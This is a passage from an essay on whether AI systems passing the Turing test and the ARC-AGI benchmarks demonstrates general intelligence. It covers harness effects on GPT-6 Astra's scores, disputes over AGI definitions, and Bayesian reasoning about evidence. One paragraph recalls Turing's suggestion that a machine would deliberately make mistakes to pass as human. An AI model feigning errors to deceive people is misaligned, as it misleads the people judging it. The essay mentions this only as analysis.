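| Llama 3.1, without the role | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the role | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the role | 21% |

If the judges had been too careless to notice any difference, ELIZA would have scored about 50%. It scored 23%, so most of them could recognise a crude machine, though nearly a quarter still mistook a program from the 1960s for the real person. Judges were right about ELIZA 77% of the time, which is close to Turing's figure of 70%. GPT-4.5 met that figure even without the role, since judges then identified the person only 64% of the time.

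A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the judges could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so the judges detected a difference between it and the people but misinterpreted it. Reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time. The result shows that GPT-4.5 fitted the judges' idea of a person better than the people did, which is not quite the same as being indistinguishable from them.

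The role only described a character, and the model had to come up with the replies, though a critic might still credit the role, not the model, for the pass. Turing expected machines to pretend. In his sample conversation, the player takes about thirty seconds to do an addition and gets it wrong, and Turing suggested that a machine would make such mistakes deliberately.

Jones and Bergen treated their result as one piece of evidence among many about the intelligence of language models, and thought the test mainly measures how humanlike a system seems. Marcus played the result down. He had already called for a better test in 2014, after Goostman's supposed pass, so he, like Block and Searle, can't be accused of dropping the test because a serious system had passed it.

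Critics who think five minutes is too short also have a precedent. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules require each of three judges to interview every candidate for two hours, so even an enthusiast had agreed in advance to a much longer test.

Someone who believed until 2025 that a five-minute pass would show intelligence, and then changed her mind, is in a different position. She may have learned something, as Hofstadter did, but she has to say what. Deep Blue was a clear counterexample because it could only play chess. GPT-4.5 can also write programs, summarise reports and translate, so to that extent Dennett's assumption was right. She could reply that judges are easier to fool than she had realised, and ELIZA's score partly supports her. But people had known since the 1960s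 how easily ELIZA won over its users.

### Chollet's definition and the first ARC test

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a different kind of test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from what it has seen. If two students speak Spanish equally well, the one who learned it in one year is a more efficient learner than the one who took ten, unless she had a head start from growing up speaking Italian.

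His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. No two puzzles have the same rule, so a test-taker shouldn't be able to solve one by memorising another.

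In 2019, Chollet argued that a program able to solve his ARC puzzles at human level could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations, including tasks that normally require humanlike fluid intelligence. He also listed weaknesses in the test, such as that nobody had established its validity and that test-takers couldn't experiment to check their guesses.

The best entry in a 2020 contest scored about 20%, mostly by trying out combinations of handwritten rules. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a set budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a breakthrough but not artificial general intelligence (AGI), because o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He predicted that o3 would score under 30% on the next version of the test, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. He said he would change his mind when nobody could invent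 tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the grids but used puzzles that combine several rules. In the launch statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, reported that language models without a reasoning stage scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in single digits. That part of Chollet's prediction was right. The part about people is less clear, because Kamradt reported only that at least two people solved each puzzle, possibly a different two each time.

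| Version | Released | Task | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Same format, with several rules combined | Single digits (launch) | Near human level after about a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn simple games without instructions | 0.50% (launch) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

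The foundation didn't always wait for a pass before replacing a test. It released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives 24.03% as the winning score in that year's contest on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation also had good reason to distrust the older format. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number code, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned the colours or named the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as a strong sign that the model had trained on ARC data. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles for practice, which would defeat a test of how well a system learns from a few examples.

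### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that over 1,200 people played the preview games and mostly succeeded, while the best AI system scored 12.58%.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is

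(h/a)²,

with a cap for systems that are faster than people. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth only 1/15 of the total. A system that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. If it took five times as many actions, which is roughly where the evaluators stop a run, it would get less than 0.3%. The best score at launch, 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, could therefore come from finishing many first levels slowly or a few levels quickly.

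ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts human performance at 100%, but this doesn't mean a typical person finishes every game. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but it used official gameplay logs, so others can check the estimate. If the estimate is right, a critic who compares a model's 48% with the official 100% would be holding the model to a standard that the average tester also missed.

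### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it shows the model the current grid, passes on the model's move, and controls how much of the earlier game the model can still see. At launch, the foundation refused to count results from specially built harnesses. It had tested one from Duke University, which let a model run code to search its record of past moves. The designers had worked with only three of the public games, and the foundation tried their harness on the others. On two games where Opus 4.6 had scored zero, the harness raised its score to 97.1% on one and left it at zero on the other. The foundation concluded that success with such harnesses on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones, though it seems to have done so on one of these two.

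OpenAI's complaint in July 2026 was more basic. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work the game out again every turn, with only its past moves and brief notes to help. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised long games instead of cutting them off, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its products, and they removed an obstacle without giving the model any information about the games. Any excuse for a failure should have to pass this kind of check, and OpenAI's did, although OpenAI ran the check itself and used the easier public games.

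In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where a model has access only to the notes it saved. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

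The standard score is the right one for comparing models from different developers, because they all face the same conditions. Astra's standard score of 62.7% is about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes a change of model with a change of harness. The 99.9% is better evidence of whether an AI system can learn these games, since people taking the test also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

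ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That is reasonable to want, but a person who could remember only her own notes might do badly too, and nobody has tested people that way.

The foundation's rule from the spring was that official scores would use no harness designed for the task, so it could have tried to dismiss the 99.9%. Instead it now publishes both figures and accepts that Astra has passed the test, so any change in the rules worked in Astra's favour.

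### What ARC Prize had promised

ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The launch announcement contains no such warning. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on the test, did give one before the test was passed, in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation Built a Game Studio*. He also said that as long as the test remained unsolved, we could be very confident that AGI hadn't arrived.

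The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. One skill that a system can't learn would refute a claim to AGI, but success at the 55 games in the set ARC Prize used for Astra can't prove it, so the test can seem like one that machines can only lose. However, some of Sol's low score came from the harness, so an unsolved test was less reliable evidence against AGI than Donkers suggested.

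Other statements made a pass sound more decisive. ARC Prize had written that we can declare the arrival of AGI once a system matches the learning efficiency of humans. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it called its human results the "receipt" for its claim that we don't yet have AGI. Readers could fairly have concluded that a system matching those results would be AGI. Mitchell warns in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* that a benchmark's name can express what its makers hope it measures, and readers can easily be misled in this way by a test with "AGI" in its name.

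Astra matched and then beat the human results. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it now reports that this was wrong. It calls the results a major milestone, but adds that the games are narrow, with fixed rules and set goals, unlike the real world.

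Chollet's definition also gives reason for caution about the score, which counts a system's actions in the new game but not what it learned before. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games could pick up a new one quickly without being an efficient learner in his sense, like the student of Spanish who already spoke Italian. ARC Prize kept most of its games private and made them unlike the public ones to limit this problem, but its report on Astra doesn't estimate how much the model had practised on similar games. The score also leaves out the cost of computing. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

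Chollet may have more to concede about language models themselves. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet recalls Chollet's view that language models are a dead end on the way to AGI. Models built on them have since done well on all three versions of his test. He replies that these models also reason while they take the test, and that models without this step still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. That difference is real, and others can check it. But OpenAI reached those scores by building on language models, which is hard to reconcile with calling them a dead end.

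### Whether the limits were known beforehand

Chess is the only one of the three tests whose best-known critic hadn't stated its limits before a machine passed it. That critic, Hofstadter, had said that beating everyone at chess would require general intelligence. His change of mind is defensible because Deep Blue clearly lacked general intelligence, whatever one thought of its chess. Block and French had published their objections to the Turing test decades before GPT-4.5 passed it. Chollet named weaknesses of ARC in 2019, and ARC-AGI-3 was meant to fix one of them, that test-takers couldn't experiment.

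Stating a limit in advance protects a critic from the charge of moving the goalposts, but it doesn't make the critic right. Searle was consistent when he gave later programs no credit, but no new test could have satisfied him.

*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay written before Astra passed, uses a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to tell good replacements from bad ones. When Uranus did not follow its predicted path, astronomers who trusted Newton's theory calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and an observer found Neptune. Followers of Ptolemy had added circles to their model of the heavens to fit what they had already seen, without predicting anything new. The essay compares the ARC series to the prediction of Neptune, because each version specifies the next ability that machines are expected to lack.

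This is fair to the series, but it gives too much weight to low scores at launch. Kamradt described ARC as a collection of tasks that are relatively easy for people and hard or impossible for AI. If designers look for tasks that machines fail, machines will fail them at first. The prediction about action efficiency was riskier, because the selection of the games didn't guarantee it, and it turned out to be false.

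ARC Prize hasn't released a fourth version of its test, but says it is exploring how to test for open-ended innovation and AI self-improvement. Both would be useful to know about, but most people have never made an original discovery, and hardly anyone could improve an AI system. If the next test requires either, a machine may fail it only because it can't do something that ordinary people can't do either. By the standard Chollet set in 2024, that failure wouldn't count against its being AGI.

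## Whether general intelligence has been reached or redefined

ARC Prize says that beating its games doesn't prove that a system has AGI. Seven months before GPT-6 Astra beat them, four professors at the University of California San Diego argued that language models already had general intelligence. Their invited comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), accuses sceptics of avoiding this conclusion by asking for more after each success. Critics reply that "general intelligence" used to mean something harder, and that the proponents have lowered the standard. Both accusations are partly about history, so we can compare them with what people wrote earlier.

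### The argument from how we judge people

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that we can still recognise clear cases. People have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator doesn't, even if it calculates very well.

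Erika Johnson, in an article for their university, explains that they look for breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They don't require a system to be perfect, master every subject, work as a brain does, or surpass people. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which almost no one achieves. They say the leading models have reached the first two.

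The main argument is an inference to the best explanation. We infer that other people understand from how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues say we should judge machines the same way, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have about language models.

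A short chat is usually enough to convince us that a stranger has general intelligence, because we already know that nearly all adults can plan a journey or learn a new card game. We don't know this about a new kind of machine. Passing several tests is also stronger evidence than passing one only if the tests don't share a weakness. If ten friends recommend a restaurant because they all read the same review, we have only one recommendation. A model's results in law, medicine and history may all depend on its having read similar questions, so one good result on an unfamiliar kind of task can be stronger evidence than another exam pass.

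### Bodies, goals and slow learning

Many critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues answer that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by the tasks people can do, some of which involve controlling a body, so they can't dismiss those tasks as anthropocentric. Will Conner adds that Hawking did have a body, and that critics who bring up embodiment usually mean learning through feedback from one's surroundings. The Hawking example shows that a person can lose most movement without losing intelligence, but it doesn't show that a system could become intelligent without ever acting on the world.

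Another objection is that models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. Conner thinks this is too quick, because general intelligence may require forming new goals in response to new situations. A person who can answer every question about running a restaurant, but never notices that the kitchen is on fire, lacks something we normally expect of intelligence. The choice between calling the missing part "intelligence" or "initiative" is partly about words, but a buyer of AI systems needs to know that it is missing either way.

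Models also need far more examples than children do to learn. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach her level plays just as well as one who took one year. That's right about chess, but it doesn't answer Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning. By his definition, the master who learned faster may be more intelligent.

Critics point out that models hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact. Chen and colleagues respond that people also have false memories and confidently assert them. A commenter at Daily Nous replies that a philosophy professor can usually say where her knowledge is shaky, and that we could check her warnings against her mistakes. This is a better objection than simply saying that models make errors, because researchers can measure how well confidence matches accuracy in both people and models.

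### The accusation of dogma

Chen and colleagues criticise hypotheses that are revised after each success so that they always predict failure at tasks just beyond what machines can already do. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of extracts from their comment, quotes them calling this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

Like the charge of moving the goalposts, the charge of special pleading depends on what a particular critic said earlier. It applies to someone who makes predictions from a theory of what models can't do, sees those predictions turn out wrong, and keeps the theory by moving the limit. Searle never predicted that machines would fail, so the charge doesn't apply to him.

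Proponents can also loosen their definition of general intelligence to fit the models. Chen and colleagues say that it doesn't require a body, goals of one's own, efficient learning or freedom from hallucination, all of which people had found lacking in language models. Each exclusion may be right, but each needs a reason that would have seemed good before anyone knew which abilities the models had. Hawking's example gives them such a reason for not requiring much movement. The example of the Oracle helps less, because the two sides disagree about whether something that only answers questions has general intelligence.

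### Evidence other than behaviour

The philosopher Edward Feser objects that Chen and colleagues assume a behavioural notion of intelligence, and Patrick Lin makes a similar complaint at Daily Nous. This is a fair criticism of their definition, which mentions only what a system can do. They also say that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. Block's lookup table shows why a definition of this kind is too generous. The criticism does not necessarily apply to their inference, because a doctor can infer a fracture from pain and swelling without thinking that a fracture consists of them.

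Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, uses the lookup table in comments at Daily Nous and in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says we should use all the information we have. In a grocery shop he can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would not be enough if he knew that many people were making convincing fake fruit. Similarly, he thinks it matters that a computer did not grow up or go to school, and that a team of engineers built it.

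The comparison with a wax apple is apt in one respect. Developers train language models on human writing, so we have a reason to expect their writing to resemble ours whether or not they understand it. But a shopper can check whether an apple is wax by biting it, while Maudlin says that no output alone, however good, would persuade him. He also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being bigger than the universe. They prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

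In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how the human mind works, so we have no rival to intelligence as an explanation of a person's behaviour. But people built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour well enough without intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what a system does. In a longer Italian essay, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he adds that a system can be too complex for us to trace each step without being mysterious in principle.

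Vannacci's argument is a version of the objection that a model only predicts the next word, and it has the same weakness, because a full account of our nerve cells would also be enough to explain human behaviour. He could answer that people count as intelligent anyway because we formed the concept by looking at them, but then a mechanical explanation can't be what disqualifies a machine. The mechanism he names is also compatible with both memorising and calculating, as in the example of the network with the 113-hour clock.

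### The accusation of redefinition

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in Nature. Their longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in many environments, including the ability to transfer knowledge to new situations. According to the paper, this meaning stayed broadly stable for years, until some people began to equate AGI with high benchmark scores or with doing economically useful work.

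Critics of Chen and colleagues object that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and are easy to game. Their example is Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that pretended to be a boy from Ukraine. This example is weak against Chen and colleagues, whose university's account of the debate mentions GPT-4.5's much stronger result in a Turing test. The critics' stronger objection is that developers train models on test questions or close imitations of them. Results on the GSM1k arithmetic problems showed that this inflates some models' scores and hardly affects others.

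They also cite economic evidence, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. If AI systems were generally intelligent, they suggest, the effects would be larger. But productivity also depends on how many firms use a technology and how well they use it. Even a brilliant graduate adds little to a firm that gives her nothing useful to do. They also object when others define AGI in economic terms, so it's odd that they rely on economic results to show that it hasn't arrived.

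Better evidence comes from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence about a source was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings, even when the researchers had told them the evidence was uncertain. This difference is also a fault that would matter to anyone relying on the models' ratings, and developers could try to correct it.

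Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into whether a system has the underlying abilities. If so, we could learn nothing about a job applicant from a work sample. They also say that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and need people to set up and correct their work. A critic can test these claims, but should specify how long the tasks must be and how much help is too much. Otherwise the standard can change each time a model improves.

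### Solved problems and new techniques

By early 2026, language models had produced correct proofs for several problems posed by Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this doesn't change their assessment. Citing Terence Tao, they say the proofs came mostly from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques, not from new or domain-general strategies. They add that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them.

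Others had played down these proofs for reasons that would apply equally to proofs by people, so they were not guilty of special pleading. A commenter at Leiter Reports quotes a paper on the AI solutions whose researchers thought the right expert could easily have solved the problems. They also thought the proofs were too simple to have attracted much attention if people had found them. Four earlier AI results had turned out to duplicate published work.

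Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite no earlier text that made new techniques a condition of general intelligence, and this requirement isn't part of the original meaning as they describe it. Their description does mention domain-general problem solving, so that half of their standard has a precedent. We don't require new techniques of people. Most people have never solved an open problem by any method, yet nobody doubts that they have general intelligence.

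Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that they are only refusing to accept the proofs as evidence for general intelligence, not using them as evidence against it. That would be reasonable, because a proof in one branch of mathematics shows little about a system's range, just as a brilliant mathematician may be bad at organising a holiday. But the same is true of a completely original proof, so the argument doesn't need the complaint about recombination. Their point about neglected problems also applies less well to the two FrontierMath Erdős conjectures that Astra solved, because Bloom had included only problems worth a serious paper.

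### What the earlier definitions required

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, ten years before Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the definition of intelligence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite. Later standards come from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of experts, OpenAI's charter, Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and a large group led by Dan Hendrycks that included Gary Marcus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes several of these standards and finds that much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differences in definition.

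| Year | Source | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Gubrud | Reason with general knowledge, and be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence |
| 2007 | Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments (a matter of degree) |
| 2016 | Müller and Bostrom | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person |
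| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | Work with a high degree of autonomy and outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| 2023 | Morris and colleagues | For "Competent AGI", match at least the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains |
| 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Have core cognitive abilities at levels comparable to those of individual people |

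All of these require breadth, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that generality was central from the start. They are also right that Chen and colleagues use a comparatively easy standard, which doesn't require autonomy, as OpenAI's charter does, or the ability to do most jobs. A few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 a little under 60% on their own scale.

But the economic definitions aren't new or obviously weaker. Gubrud's definition was already about doing the work of people, and so was Müller and Bostrom's. The charter is more demanding than theirs, because it requires a system to outperform people, not just equal a typical worker. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the companies' definitions political instruments. A company that sells AI to businesses does have a reason to emphasise valuable work, but that doesn't make its standard low.

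The meaning wasn't very stable either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) mentions a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Some expectations became easier to meet over time. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports Mitchell's observation that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it was clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. So the critics can say that the standard for physical tasks fell after machines had failed to meet it.

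Legg and Hutter's definition causes Quattrociocchi and colleagues more trouble. In its mathematical form, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simple environments count for more. One with a 10-bit description has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. An agent that is superb at chess and useless at everything else gets a low score, which fits the claim that AGI is about range.

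However, the formula measures only what the agent achieves, not how it works, so over a limited time a big enough lookup table could score as well as any other agent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues criticise others for treating behaviour as decisive evidence of intelligence without enough attention to mechanisms, but the definition they present as the original standard is based entirely on behaviour. The formula also has no pass mark, and nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. It therefore can't be used to determine whether a given language model has reached AGI.

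Hendrycks and colleagues don't reject test batteries either. They adapted theirs from psychological tests for people, so it is open to the questions about validity that Sühr and colleagues raise about all such borrowing. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues placed the language models of 2023 at "Emerging AGI", with "Competent AGI" not yet achieved. Applying the term to a language model in 2026 was therefore not new, but Morris and colleagues meant only the lowest level of AGI.

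Chen and colleagues claim that current models fulfil Turing's vision of machine intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have shared their assumption that people have general intelligence. Turing's paper is about whether machines can think, and Easwaran finds only one use of the word "intelligence" in it after the title. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, adds that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that people adopted for something beyond ordinary AI and that now suggests science-fiction robots. A reader could accept that a chatbot has broad abilities like a person's and still find "AGI" misleading.

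### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports outside doubts, including a warning that the model's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. On ARC-AGI-3, at least, Astra's two scores differed because of how much of its own reasoning the model could keep between moves.

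Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's launch materials don't formally claim AGI, and compares the model with the company's charter. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. These figures show progress towards the autonomy that the charter requires, but without human scores on the same tasks, they don't show that Astra outperforms people. The charter's wording also isn't limited to computer work, so it seems to include nursing and plumbing.

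Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Brockman shared this and wrote that we were moving into the AGI era, whether one counted from this model, the last one or the next one. It is hard to see what result could count against Brockman's claim, since it leaves open which model it is about. In an earlier interview, reported by R&D World, Huang had said that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The charge of lowering the standard is much fairer against Huang than against Chen and colleagues, because creating one lucky app requires hardly any breadth.

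Marcus complained that Huang had given no evidence and no definition, and called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He published a ten-point definition and said that Astra met only one or two of the points. He also said that Astra falls short "by conventional definitions", which is less helpful because those definitions differ over jobs, autonomy and the physical world. Developers can at least see from the ten points what Marcus requires. If a later model meets all ten and he then adds an eleventh, they can use the original list to show that he raised his standard after it was met.

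## How much a passed test should change one's mind

A passed test is usually some evidence that a system has a capacity, but rarely proof. People often argue as if it must be either proof or worthless, when they need to settle how strong the evidence is. Bayes' theorem is the standard way to work this out. Using it to judge whether a machine understands haiku requires some facts about the test, but even without them we can use it to catch people who treat passes and failures inconsistently.

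### Bayes' rule

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If we think there is a 20% chance that a test-taker has capacity C, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. After a pass, we calculate

new odds = old odds × P(pass | C) / P(pass | not C),

where P(pass | C) is the probability that a taker with the capacity passes, and P(pass | not C) is the probability that a taker without it passes. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. Doctors use the same ratio for medical tests, dividing the share of sick patients who test positive by the share of healthy patients who do.

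Here is an example with invented numbers. We give a person and a machine the same test, and start with a 20% probability that each has the capacity it tests for. A person or machine with the capacity passes 90% of the time. A person without it passes only 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18. A pass raises the odds that the person has the capacity from 0.25 to 4.5, and the probability from 20% to 82%. A machine without the capacity passes 60% of the time, perhaps because it can exploit cues in the wording. Its likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a pass raises the probability only to 27%.

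The same rule leaves us fairly confident about the person and doubtful about the machine. This isn't special pleading if there is evidence for the 60%. An evaluator can look for that evidence by giving the test to systems that everyone agrees lack the capacity. Jones and Bergen's Turing test included ELIZA as such a system, and judges chose it as the human 23% of the time. The 23% is only a starting point, since a more fluent program might fool more judges without being any more intelligent.

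Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of deaths in the United States in 2000, when a randomly chosen American had a 0.9% chance of dying. Learning that the person was at least 75 multiplies the odds of death by about ten, but the chance is still only 8.2%. Similarly, a critic who thought a capacity very unlikely before the test can accept that a pass is good evidence and still doubt that the system has the capacity, but then has to defend that initial judgment.

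The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who start with different beliefs can agree on how well a hypothesis predicts a result. Suppose two people put the probability that a system has a capacity at 0.2 and 0.8, and agree that a pass is 18 times as likely if it has the capacity as if it doesn't. A pass takes them to 0.82 and 0.99, and they can trace their remaining disagreement to their starting beliefs. In arguments about AI, people usually disagree about the ratio too. It would help if each side said how often it thinks a system without the capacity would pass.

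### Changing the estimate after the result

Suppose that before the test the critic says a machine without the capacity would pass 60% of the time. After the machine passes, he raises that figure to 90%, the same as for a machine with the capacity. The likelihood ratio is now 1, so his belief that the machine has the capacity stays at 0.20. But on the new figure both kinds of machine also fail equally often, so a failure would have left his belief at 0.20 too. If he was ready to count a failure as evidence against the machine, he didn't believe the 90% figure before the test.

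| | Person | Machine | Machine, with the critic's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing with the capacity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of passing without it | 5% | 60% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 18 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Belief after a pass | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.11 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Belief after a failure | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The inconsistency follows from a general law that Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, names in his title. Our present belief must equal the average of the beliefs we would hold after each possible result, weighted by how probable we think each result is:

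P(C) = P(C | pass) · P(pass) + P(C | fail) · P(fail).

In the original machine example, the chance of a pass is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. The right-hand side is then about 0.27 × 0.66 + 0.06 × 0.34, or 0.20, the starting belief. If a critic says that a pass would leave his belief at 0.20, and he thinks both results are possible, the equation balances only if a failure would leave it at 0.20 too. Anyone who would lower his belief after a failure therefore has to raise it at least a little after a pass.

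Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and attacked the trials in a book of 1631. Accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. Somebody who followed a single case would have heard only one of these arguments, but Spee had known many of the accused and had heard both. It is similarly hard to tell from one remark about one score whether a critic is making this mistake, since we also need to know what he would have said about the opposite result.

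A critic can reasonably raise his estimate of how often a machine without the capacity would pass if he learns something new, such as that the questions had leaked. The pass itself can also make him suspect the test. Suppose he thinks it as likely as not that the questions contain a shortcut. A machine without the capacity would pass 90% of the time if there is a shortcut and 30% of the time if there isn't, which averages 60%. After a pass, his belief in the shortcut should rise from 0.50 to 0.68. His belief in the capacity should still rise to 0.27, because the 60% already allowed for a possible shortcut. If he now replaces the 60% with 90% and recalculates, he counts the same suspicion twice.

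For the same reason, people who trust chess less as a test after a machine wins should also raise their opinion of the machine slightly, unless they have separate evidence about it, as they did with Deep Blue.

### Failures, excuses and repeated passes

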